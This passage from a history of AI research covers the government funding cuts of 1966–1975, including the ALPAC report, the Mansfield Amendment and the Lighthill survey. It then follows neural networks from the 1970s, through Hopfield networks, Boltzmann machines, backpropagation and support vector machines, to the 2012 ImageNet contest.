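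His rule fits the perceptron machines of the 1960s but fails badly for neural networks as a whole, which made most of their progress decades later. A programme manager in 1966 could not have known this. He would have seen large promises, modest results and a group at SRI that was losing confidence in its own approach. Denicoff also had a reason to think extra money would have made little difference, since his own office had not provided it.

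The effect would also have depended on what the money bought. Rosenblatt wanted bigger machines, but a bigger machine with the same training problem would have hit the same limit. In his 1962 book he had suggested a cheaper way to start on training the earlier connections, by exploring the problem with simulations and hoping that a theory would follow. That required computer time and graduate students, both of which ARPA gave to the symbolic laboratories in large amounts. Several well-supported groups working on the problem for ten years might have found backpropagation earlier, although nobody can say how likely this was.

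Papert gave some evidence that a lack of computing power did not hold back neural networks for long. He wrote in 1988 that the influential new demonstrations of neural networks all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was criticizing the revival, which he attributed more to cultural fashion than to new technology. But if he was right about the computers, researchers in 1970 lacked a training method, and by then very few people had funding to look for one.

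## What did governments cut between 1966 and 1975, and why?

By the mid-1960s, symbolic AI received most of the funding, so it had the most to lose. Machine translation lost its funding first.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had spent about $20 million on machine translation by the mid-1960s, mainly to read Russian science. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the committee, and its members included two researchers who had worked on machine translation.

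In an early statement of the committee's views, Pierce (1965) wrote that an agency might fund such research either to gain knowledge in a challenging field relevant to its mission or because it saw a clear, near-term prospect of saving money or doing a job better. The committee thought most of the funding had been given for the second, practical reason, so it compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost.

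The National Academies report defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text into useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, a group at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output in 1962. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

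The Air Force had been running a system in Ohio since February 1964. The National Academies figures for it, which come from a consultant's study, look close at first. The last row comes from Nelson (1967), who described the report in *Science*.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Treatment of overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with human correction | $36 (Russian words) | Leaves out overhead and the cost of the equipment |
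| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | Leaves out overhead |
| Contract translators working for the Air Force | $33 (Russian words) | Includes the contractor's overhead |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office | $16 (English words) | Price charged to the customer |

Machine translation cost more than the contractors, even excluding the cost of the computer. Human correction was 31 percent of its cost, or about $11 per 1,000 words.

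The committee also found that correcting machine output was no faster than translating from scratch. The 23 translators in the National Academies test averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The fastest worked almost five times as fast as the slowest when translating, but only about three times as fast when correcting. Machine output probably helped slow translators and held back fast ones.

An agency could save money by leaving the output uncorrected, but it then took longer to read. According to the translation company Pangeanic, the committee assumed that raw output took twice as long to read as a good translation. Each additional reader lost more time, while a good translation was paid for only once, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Corrected output from the Air Force system took 109 days, while the government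 translation office guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days and could have doubled its output immediately. The committee was puzzled, as Nelson reported, that anyone would spend heavily on "the mechanization of a small and already economically depressed industry".

The case against the existing machine translation systems was strong on practical grounds but weaker on intellectual ones. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had worked on language processing in the 1950s, later agreed that machine translation had failed as a technology but denied that it had been intellectually worthless. Its researchers had already learned, for example, that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before considering its meaning. ALPAC (1966) recommended further spending, including on machine aids for human translators, but funders mostly acted on its criticism. Hutchins (1996) wrote that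 the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and that an interest in machine translation became "something to keep quiet about". The $20 million often quoted in accounts of the cut is what the agencies had already spent, not the amount they cut.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress imposed the next restriction for reasons unrelated to AI. During the Vietnam War, Senator Mike Mansfield and others worried that the military had too much influence over university research. Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM dates the resulting law to 1973, while other accounts give 1969.

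The statutes support the earlier date. Section 203 of the military procurement act for fiscal year 1970, which became law in November 1969, barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. A year later, Congress softened the test in the act for fiscal year 1971, which required only that the Secretary of Defense see a potential relationship to a military function. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, so neither the restriction nor the new name dates from 1973.

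The strict wording therefore applied for only one fiscal year, and almost any AI project has some potential military use, so the law alone cannot explain cuts made in 1974 or 1975. It did change what ARPA's managers had to show. In the 1960s they had funded laboratories with few specific objectives, but now they wanted projects with an application and a deadline. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, pressed AI researchers to work on jobs such as reading Morse code through noise.

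Some of the pressure was a reaction to the researchers' own promises. The roboticist Hans Moravec told the writer Daniel Crevier that his colleagues could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. He recalled officials at the agency talking about teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is one researcher's memory, but it suggests that officials acted partly out of annoyance and not only because of the law.

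### The end of Shakey

SRI's former neural network group had persuaded ARPA to fund Shakey, a robot that was hard to defend to a manager who wanted applications. It moved slowly through a few specially prepared rooms, found blocks and wedges with a television camera, and planned how to push them to where the operator wanted them. ARPA stopped funding Shakey in 1972 and did not want another mobile robot. SRI's next large AI project for the agency was a program meant to guide an inexperienced mechanic through the repair of an air compressor. Rosen moved to industrial automation, with money from the National Science Foundation and companies.

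SRI's researchers thus lost the robot but kept much of their funding. The project had also produced A*, a method of finding the shortest route through a network of points, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each route, A* adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. The three researchers proved that if the estimate is never too high, the first complete route A* selects is the shortest. Programmers still use A* in route planning and computer games.

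### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971, after the Mansfield Amendment, ARPA began a speech programme that cost about $3 million a year, so the agency had not simply turned against AI. A study group under Allen Newell set numerical targets for the end of the programme's fifth year. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met nearly all of them in 1976, according to figures in the speech scientist Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme.

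| | Target | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Five |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing | A few times slower than speech, on a machine doing 100 million instructions per second | About 28 million instructions per second of speech |

Harpy needed less than a tenth of the computing the target allowed, but nobody in the programme had a machine that ran 100 million instructions per second. The researchers' PDP-10 ran roughly a third of a million per second and took well over a minute to process one second of speech.

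Harpy stored every sentence it could accept, in every expected pronunciation, as paths through one network of about 15,000 states. It compared the incoming sound with the network piece by piece, and at each step it kept only the paths that matched nearly as well as the best one. This worked because the grammar allowed only about 33 words, on average, to come next at any point. A five-word sequence therefore had about 39 million possible combinations, compared with a million billion if any of 1,000 words could follow any other.

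The other systems did worse. Carnegie Mellon's second entry, Hearsay-II, came close to Harpy's accuracy, but in a much smaller test with one speaker. Bolt, Beranek and Newman's system understood 44 percent of its test sentences, and the one from System Development Corporation and SRI understood 24 percent.

DARPA then declined to pay for a second five-year programme. According to a common account, the agency felt cheated and cancelled the $3 million contract in 1974, but the systems were still running in 1976, so that date cannot apply to the whole programme. The complaint is believable, because DARPA had hoped for a machine that could take commands from a pilot, and Harpy understood only sentences built to a fixed pattern. The researchers could answer that the targets had allowed an artificial grammar from the start. They had met the specification, but it did not describe a system the agency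 wanted to use.

### Why Britain asked a mathematician

British AI depended on the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science. The largest British AI centre was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had founded the group in 1963. He wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots. The chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him from Cambridge in 1967. They wanted to use computers to understand the brain.

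The three soon fell out. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, mentions quarrels over administration and access to computers, and Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. Howe, who took over Gregory's group and later ran the department, saw the discord at first hand. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the SRC ordered a review because it had heard about the discord. Bushell thinks requests to the SRC for expensive American computers added to its concern. Haigh goes further and writes that the SRC wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

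The reviewer was Sir James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics who held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view from outside the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers that the council had given him initial guidance. The papers also contain his expenses claim for 39 days of work at £12.60 a day. Lighthill finished in July 1972, and the SRC published his survey the next year with four replies.

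### Lighthill's three categories

*Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) divided the field into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or assembling products. Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, covered models of the brain and of human psychology. The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted as one.

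Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. In A, he praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and called machine translation the most notorious disappointment, citing the American review of 1966. He was gentler about C. Some biologists wanted to keep theorists off the computers until experimenters had all the computer time they needed, but he thought speculative work on neural networks helped produce ideas, provided the theorists learned the facts about the brain.

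He thought Category B had failed as a bridge between A and C. He wrote that its robots used a discouraging amount of computer time to tell simple objects apart, and needed formidable engineering to coordinate eye and hand about as well as an octopus can learn to. He also wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Without B, he argued, nothing held A and C together. He expected the field to split within 25 years, with A joining engineering and C joining biology and psychology.

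### The argument from combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that general-purpose programs run into a combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying sequences of actions, with n choices at each of r steps, has nʳ sequences to check. Ten choices and 12 steps give a trillion sequences. A computer checking a million per second would need about 12 days to try them all. With 14 steps, it would need more than three years. A computer ten times as fast could search only one step further in the same time, so faster hardware would not make the method practical.

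A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can make the search much smaller. Needham's example was going to London first to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh. If such rules cut the choices at each step from ten to three, 12 steps give only 531,441 sequences, which the same computer can search in about half a second.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but objected that people had to supply them separately for each subject. Chess programs, for example, chose moves with a formula that rated positions by many features, and human players had worked out the features and their weights. He concluded that the intelligence in such programs came from people, and that a program with broad knowledge and general ability was not a realistic prospect for the 20th century.

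Lighthill tested this view against the most impressive program of the day, which Terry Winograd of MIT had written to move blocks on an imaginary table and discuss them in ordinary English. He greatly admired the work, but pointed out that the program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and that a wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

### The replies

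Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reprints the four replies that the SRC published. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the fullest defence of category B. He said the letter should stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding general principles of intelligent behaviour in any machine or animal. He thought robots were useful because they forced researchers to deal with real scenes, which had turned out to be much messier than expected. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, he wrote, and nobody could yet say how far good heuristics would overcome it. But he did not help Edinburgh's case, because he put much British work about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million.

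Needham basically agreed with Lighthill. He granted that general principles of search might exist, since Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had found one, but he doubted there were many more. He called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, and warned that refusing money to everything under that label would be as disastrous as giving it all special treatment.

Longuet-Higgins also sided with Lighthill against his own colleague. He thought that AI's main scientific value lay in testing theories of the mind, for which he suggested the name "cognitive science". He disagreed with Lighthill mainly over which theories to test, preferring programs that modelled thought and language to models of nerve tissue.

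Michie compared research robots to wind tunnels. He wrote that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel. He argued that AI needed a similar theory and that robots were equipment for testing it. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work but never asked for their opinions. Michie pointed out that a panel of the SRC's own computing committee had recently recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, so the council already had contrary advice from computer specialists when it received Lighthill's.

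In 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London on the claim that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford. By then Edinburgh's robot Freddy could assemble objects from a heap of parts. It was far from general-purpose, but its ability was hard to reconcile with a purely negative account of robotics.

McCarthy objected in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific work, the study of problem solving as such. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that it relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would require AI. But he agreed with some of the criticism, writing that too many researchers got a computer to do something new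 and reported it without explaining how the program worked.

Both sides accepted that blind search fails and that programs need knowledge, but they disagreed about whether anyone would find general ways to represent and acquire it. Lighthill's forecast held for the rest of the century. Even Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, combined very fast search with a scoring formula that people had largely designed. But Lighthill may still have been wrong to discourage the research, because a problem that takes more than 25 years to solve may be worth starting on.

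### What happened to British AI

Lighthill's survey contains no costed recommendations, and he removed his comments on particular British projects before publication. The survey still damaged AI research in Britain. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the SRC. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly, but neither source gives a figure for the cut.

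The University of Edinburgh held its own inquiry, which in 1974 recommended keeping AI but merging the groups into one department. Michie got a separate research unit, which *AI & Robotics @ Edinburgh* (Tate, 2022) dates from 1973 to 1977. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The merged department had only four academic staff before government money returned in 1983, and 15 afterwards. Yet David Warren developed an influential version of the programming language Prolog there, and the department began teaching undergraduates in 1974. Research also continued at Sussex and Essex, so claims that Britain completely dismantled its AI research are wrong.

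Lighthill was pleased with the outcome. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while "Michie moved to the sidelines". This fits the suspicion that the review was partly about Michie, but Lighthill wrote the letter ten years after the review and may have been describing a result he had not planned.

Agar thinks Lighthill was also acting on a sincere belief, held throughout his career, that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had once delayed a major paper on aircraft noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. This belief explains his dislike of category B, which served no outside user. It explains his approval of C less well, because he valued brain research as knowledge for its own sake. A and C each had an established neighbouring field whose researchers could check the results. Agar also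 found an irony in the papers. In the 1960s Michie had drawn the field for the SRC as two large areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it, and Agar believes Lighthill based his own division of the field on that drawing, directly or indirectly.

### Did Lighthill's report cause cuts abroad?

American researchers protested against the report. Nilsson and ten colleagues from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and Rosen wrote separately two weeks later. Howe believes the loss of confidence also reached the United States, but to a lesser extent.

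Haigh doubts that Lighthill's attack on one controversial British laboratory led to funding cuts elsewhere, and the dates support him. Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment more than three years before Lighthill's survey appeared, and ARPA had already stopped funding Shakey. The speech programme continued for three years after the survey and ended because of its own results. At most, the survey gave sceptical American officials another argument for cuts they were already making.

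These decisions also had little to do with perceptrons. Olazaran dates the defeat of neural networks to the late 1960s, before most of the cuts. The translation systems used dictionaries and grammar rules, Shakey planned with logic, and Harpy's "network" was a map of permitted sentences that used knowledge built in by its designers. Lighthill did not discuss Minsky and Papert's book, and he was less critical of neural networks as models of the brain than of robots. He might have been harder on a perceptron built to find ships in photographs, since he thought pattern recognition had not yet matched conventional methods.

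Accounts that treat the book and the cuts as a single winter also obscure how differently the two sides fared. Rosenblatt's opponents had the Pentagon's support when the perceptron projects failed, but several lost part of it a few years later. The SRI group lost projects both times, first Minos and then Shakey.

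## How did neural network research survive, return and lose favour again?

None of the three American groups that built perceptrons in the 1960s had found a general method for training a network's inner units. The researchers who kept neural networks going in the 1970s mostly chose problems that did not need such a method. Olazaran names twelve of these researchers in a list he calls incomplete. Five worked in the United States, five in Europe and two in Japan, and most considered their subject brain research or psychology, not AI.

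| Researcher | Where | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Grossberg | MIT, then Boston University | Networks that sort patterns into categories without a teacher |
| James Anderson | Brown University | Memories that recall a whole pattern from a part of it |
| Teuvo Kohonen | Helsinki University of Technology | Similar memories, and later maps that put similar inputs side by side |
| Shun-ichi Amari | University of Tokyo | Mathematical theory of learning and of networks with loops |
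| Kunihiko Fukushima | NHK, the Japanese broadcaster | Layered networks for vision |
| Christoph von der Malsburg | Max Planck Institute, Göttingen | A model of how visual cells come to respond to lines of different slopes |

The memories that Anderson and Kohonen studied show how these researchers avoided the training problem. To store a pair of patterns, the network strengthens every connection between units that are on together. If it later receives part of the first pattern, enough strengthened connections are still active to produce the second. Training therefore never requires finding which inner unit caused an error. Fukushima's best-known network, published in 1980, had several layers but also learned without passing errors backward. Each layer detected features in small patches of the layer below and tolerated small shifts in their position, so the network could recognise a digit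 that had moved.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist who later led the revival, told Olazaran that these people had worked "pretty much in isolation". Some also left neural network research. David Marr, who had published influential neural theories of the brain between 1969 and 1971, turned to symbolic methods for vision because he thought explanations in terms of neurons did not address what the brain was computing.

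### Missing from the textbooks

Computer science students of the period heard almost nothing about this work. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used textbook, published in 1977 by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in learning and vision. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, writing of the many attempts to build learning programs from random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

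That verdict was defensible for Rosenblatt's randomly wired machines, but it left out the associative memories, which worked. The omission affected far more people than it would have in 1969. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, more than six times as many as ten years earlier, although AI was still an optional course. Haigh adds in Communications of the ACM that much work on pattern recognition went on in engineering schools, whose researchers had never considered themselves part of AI. Students at those schools could therefore still learn about neural networks.

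### Hopfield's network

John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had moved into molecular biology, became interested in the brain after speaking at a neuroscience meeting, where he saw "a desperate need for theory". In the network he published in 1982, every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions. Each unit is either +1 or −1. The units update one at a time in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative.

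To store a pattern, the designer sets the weight between two units to +1 if the pattern gives them the same value and to −1 if it gives them different values. Suppose a network of four units stores (+1, +1, −1, −1) and then starts from a damaged copy, (+1, −1, −1, −1). The second unit receives +1 from each of the other three. Its sum is 3, so it switches to +1, which restores the pattern. The other units already match the signs of their sums, so they don't change.

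Hopfield could prove that such a network always settles. He defined a quantity called the energy:

E = −(sum over all pairs of units of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. A unit switches only when its value has the opposite sign to its weighted sum, and each switch lowers the energy by twice the size of that sum. In the example the energy falls from 0 to −6. The network has finitely many states, so its energy cannot keep falling forever and the switching must stop. Physicists recognised the formula from models of magnetic materials, in which each atom tends to line up with the field its neighbours produce. However, Hopfield found that recall became unreliable beyond about 15 patterns for every 100 units.

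This network has no inner units, so it did not address the old training problem. Its main effect was to bring people into the field. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who ran a neural network company, estimated that Hopfield and his early converts had recruited about a third of the field by the beginning of 1986. Liu finds similar networks in Rosenblatt's work of 1960 and in a 1971 paper by Kaoru Nakano. Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker circulated a report with the same kind of energy argument in 1981, but it had far less effect. Hopfield's standing as a physicist therefore probably explains much of his network's influence. He told Olazaran that he could not separate the effect of his reputation from the appeal of the mathematics.

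### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton, who had written his doctorate on vision under Longuet-Higgins, organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California. They thought that scattered researchers were doing the same work without knowing it. Two years later Rumelhart and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group at the University of California, San Diego. Rumelhart had previously worked with symbolic methods. In the late 1960s he had read *Perceptrons* together with Minsky's collection on symbolic methods, and had adopted the collection's approach.

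Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard supplied a favourite argument of these researchers. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person recognises a face in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain has time for fewer than a hundred steps in a row, while AI programs of the time needed millions. This is good evidence that the brain does many things at once, but it does not show that a machine has to work the same way.

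Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, with David Ackley, then extended Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine. It has inner units, and each unit switches on with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. Training compares how often two units are on together when the trainer holds the outer units at the values of an example and when the network runs freely. If they are on together more often in the first case, the weight between them goes up, and if less often, it goes down. The rule applies to inner units as well, which is why Olazaran calls it the first powerful technique for training a multilayer network. But training was slow, because the machine had to run for a long time to measure how often each pair of units was on together.

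Hinton's attachment to this method delayed backpropagation. In recollections that Liu collects, Hinton says he told Rumelhart that under backpropagation, inner units that started identical would stay identical, and that it would get stuck at poor solutions. Random starting weights removed the first objection. When Hinton finally tried backpropagation, he trained a network to pass one of eight signals through three inner units. He decided it had failed because the weights did not look right to him, but then he checked the error and found that it was zero.

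### One step of backpropagation

The smallest network with an inner unit has one input x, one inner unit h and one output y, joined by the weights w and v. Both units use the smooth curve σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so

h = σ(wx) and y = σ(vh)

Let x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 1, and let the target t be 1. The inner unit then gives 0.622 and the output is 0.651. The error, E = ½(t − y)², is 0.0610. The question is how much a small change in w would change E. The change acts on h, then on y, then on E, and the chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along this path:

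dE/dw = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

= −0.3492 × 0.2273 × 1 × 0.2350 × 1 = −0.0187

The terms y(1 − y) and h(1 − h) are the slopes of the two units' curves. The result is negative, so raising w lowers the error.

The formula for the other weight, −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × h, contains the same first two factors and gives −0.0494. The program computes these factors once at the output and passes their product back, which is why the method is called backpropagation. If each weight moves by the size of its result, w becomes 0.519, v becomes 1.049 and the error falls to 0.0582. In a larger network, an inner unit adds up the values passed back from every unit it feeds.

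Backpropagation uses one backward pass to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error. A program could instead change one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the error fell, but a network with 20,000 weights would need 20,000 extra runs for each step.

The on-off units of the 1960s had no usable slope to put into this formula. The slope of a smooth unit, h(1 − h), is never more than 0.25, so a signal that passes back through ten such units joined by weights of about 1 shrinks to a millionth of its size or less. Networks with many layers therefore learned extremely slowly near the input.

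### The earlier inventors

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in 1986, in *Nature* and in the PDP group's two-volume book. Seppo Linnainmaa had already described the general procedure in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He was studying how rounding errors early in a long calculation affect the result, which is mathematically the same question as how an early weight affects the final error. Control engineers had published closely related methods in the 1960s.

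Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, saw the connection with neural networks in the early 1970s. He told Minsky that the idea overcame the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, but by Werbos's account Minsky found it unpromising. His examiners first called his work too complicated, then called it too simple for a doctorate after he had reduced it to the training method. His 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting, and he first published a proposal to use it in neural networks in 1982.

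Minsky confirmed that someone had brought him the idea but could not remember the person's name, which Olazaran supplied. Werbos also suspected that his idea had reached the PDP group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after 1986. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France found similar methods in about 1985, so independent discovery is quite plausible.

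Papert, who thought the method had long been obvious, conceded to Olazaran that anyone who wanted to work on it in the 1960s or 1970s "wouldn't have gotten much funding". Werbos's experience fits this. He had a workable answer to the problem that had stopped Widrow and Rosen, but for ten years hardly anyone with funding or students wanted it.

### Conferences and DARPA's money

Interest rose very quickly once the method was known. These figures come from Olazaran, except the one for Denver, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives.

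| Meeting | People |
|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah, 1986 | 160 |
| San Diego, June 1987 | About 1,500 |
| Denver, November 1987 | About 750 |
| San Diego, 1988 | 2,200 |

MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the attendance at the 1987 San Diego meeting as almost 2,000. The table also somewhat overstates the growth, because the first two meetings were small workshops and the organisers at Snowbird had to turn people away. But the number of researchers publishing on neural networks rose steeply in the same years. Widrow went to Snowbird after some twenty years away from the subject. When a speaker remarked that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself, because nobody knew what he looked like.

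DARPA asked for position papers on neural networks in 1987 and received almost 300. It then commissioned the review that Widrow directed, whose panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and what other methods could do the same job. In his introduction, Widrow warned that "hype and extravagant claims" were making the field controversial among scientists.

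The review led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, though Widrow had wanted five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored it, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* had described the programme beforehand as a two-year "seed grant". DARPA had reason to be cautious, since it had already spent some $500 million on AI in ten years and the market for expert systems was collapsing. One aim of the smaller programme was to test neural networks against conventional methods, the comparison Feynman had raised in his third question.

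Lupo announced the proposal at the 1988 conference in San Diego, where Minsky also spoke. Minsky opened with "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil", and joked that he had been wrong about Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, but had not admitted it yet. Some listeners took this as an apology for *Perceptrons*. According to the report Olazaran cites, Minsky spent the rest of the talk repeating his current criticisms of backpropagation, so he had probably changed his tone more than his opinion.

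### Support vector machines

Neural networks had some successes in the 1990s. A group at Bell Laboratories that included LeCun trained them to read handwritten digits, using ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. By then many researchers were turning to the support vector machine, a rival method that Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues had developed at the same laboratories.

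A perceptron stops learning at the first set of weights that gets every example right. A support vector machine looks for the weights that do so by the widest margin, which tends to make fewer mistakes on new examples. It also has a cheap way of using very many tests at once. Suppose it compares two images x and z, each with 400 points, by computing

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x₄₀₀z₄₀₀ + 1)²

This takes about 400 multiplications. When multiplied out, the formula contains a term for each of the 79,800 pairs of different points, so the machine can use all the pairs without listing them. It can therefore learn exclusive-or, which depends on a pair of points.

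Neural networks had thus lost ground to the support vector machine, which has a single layer of trainable weights on top of fixed tests, the arrangement that Minsky and Papert had analysed. Support vector machines were attractive because they were reliable to train: the training problem has one best solution, and standard methods find it. Backpropagation can end at a poor solution, and the result depends on the starting weights, the number of units and the size of the steps. Many neural network papers of the early 1990s had also tested new methods only on toy problems, or had not compared them with existing ones.

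### Evidence for the second slump

Most accounts of this period come from people whose papers were rejected and who later turned out to be right. Documents of the time support some of their complaints. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports a pattern that the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference noticed in 2000. Submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. The conference had begun as the Denver meeting of 1987. The pattern does not prove prejudice, since the neural network papers may have been weaker. But Platt was unlikely to be biased towards neural networks, as he had invented a fast way to train support vector machines.

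Topic counts show the same pattern. *Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) used a program to sort the abstracts of papers from 32 conferences and journals into topics. Between 1987 and 2018, both neural network topics lost much of their early share as support vector machines became popular, and then regained interest. Part of the fall came from changes in the set of publications, such as the addition of a large web conference in 2001. Because the literature was growing, a smaller share also does not necessarily mean fewer papers. Planning and reasoning, the core of symbolic AI, lost share too.

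In research on language, *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) finds that support vector machines first appeared in the papers of the main professional association in 2000 and ranked as the most influential algorithm by 2004. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) compares its own list, based on a count of 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016, with a list of leading algorithms that specialists drew up in 2007. Both lists include support vector machines, but only the later one includes neural networks. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compares citations of 106,278 neural network publications with citations of 65,522 symbolic ones, but this is less useful here because its search terms put support vector machines in neither group.

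These sources support the view that neural networks did lose standing from the mid-1990s to the late 2000s, at least at the leading conferences. They gained standing in teaching, however. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 book, the new standard AI textbook, had one chapter of 27 on neural networks, and Haigh remembers that students of the time considered them new and exciting.

### Canadian money

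Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports long-term research groups, helped to pay for the move. In 2004 it agreed to fund a programme on neural computation led by Hinton. The programme's members included LeCun, by then at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The funding was modest and mostly paid for meetings. Members recall that when the Neural Information Processing Systems conference rejected their workshop proposal in 2007, they used Canadian money to hold their own workshop nearby.

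In 2006 Hinton's group showed that a network with many layers learned much better if researchers first trained it one layer at a time, without giving it the right answers, and then applied backpropagation. The group promoted such work under the name "deep learning". The Canadian programme clearly kept this circle together, but other neural network research continued outside it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland developed important networks without belonging to the programme, and Simard and his colleagues were working at Microsoft.

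### The image recognition contest of 2012

The ImageNet contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million labelled examples for training. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test photographs. The best rival entry, which used hand-designed features, missed 26.2 percent. Every entry was scored on the same hidden test images, so sceptics could not attribute the gap to a choice of problem that favoured the network.

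The network learned by backpropagation, a method published 26 years earlier, and its layers resembled Fukushima's and LeCun's. Much of the change was in scale. Two graphics processors, made for video games, trained it in less than a week on far more examples than earlier groups had. Its inner units also had a slope of 1 whenever they were on, instead of the sigmoid's maximum of 0.25, so the error signal faded less as it passed back through the layers. Within a few years neural networks had displaced the older methods in image and speech recognition.

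The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton for their work on neural networks. It emphasised Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machine, which both borrowed from physics, although the winning network of 2012 used neither. Schmidhuber objected that the award overlooked earlier work, including a 1972 paper by Amari on networks like Hopfield's. Rumelhart was ineligible because he had died in 2011.

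## Why did AI funding collapse at the end of the 1980s?

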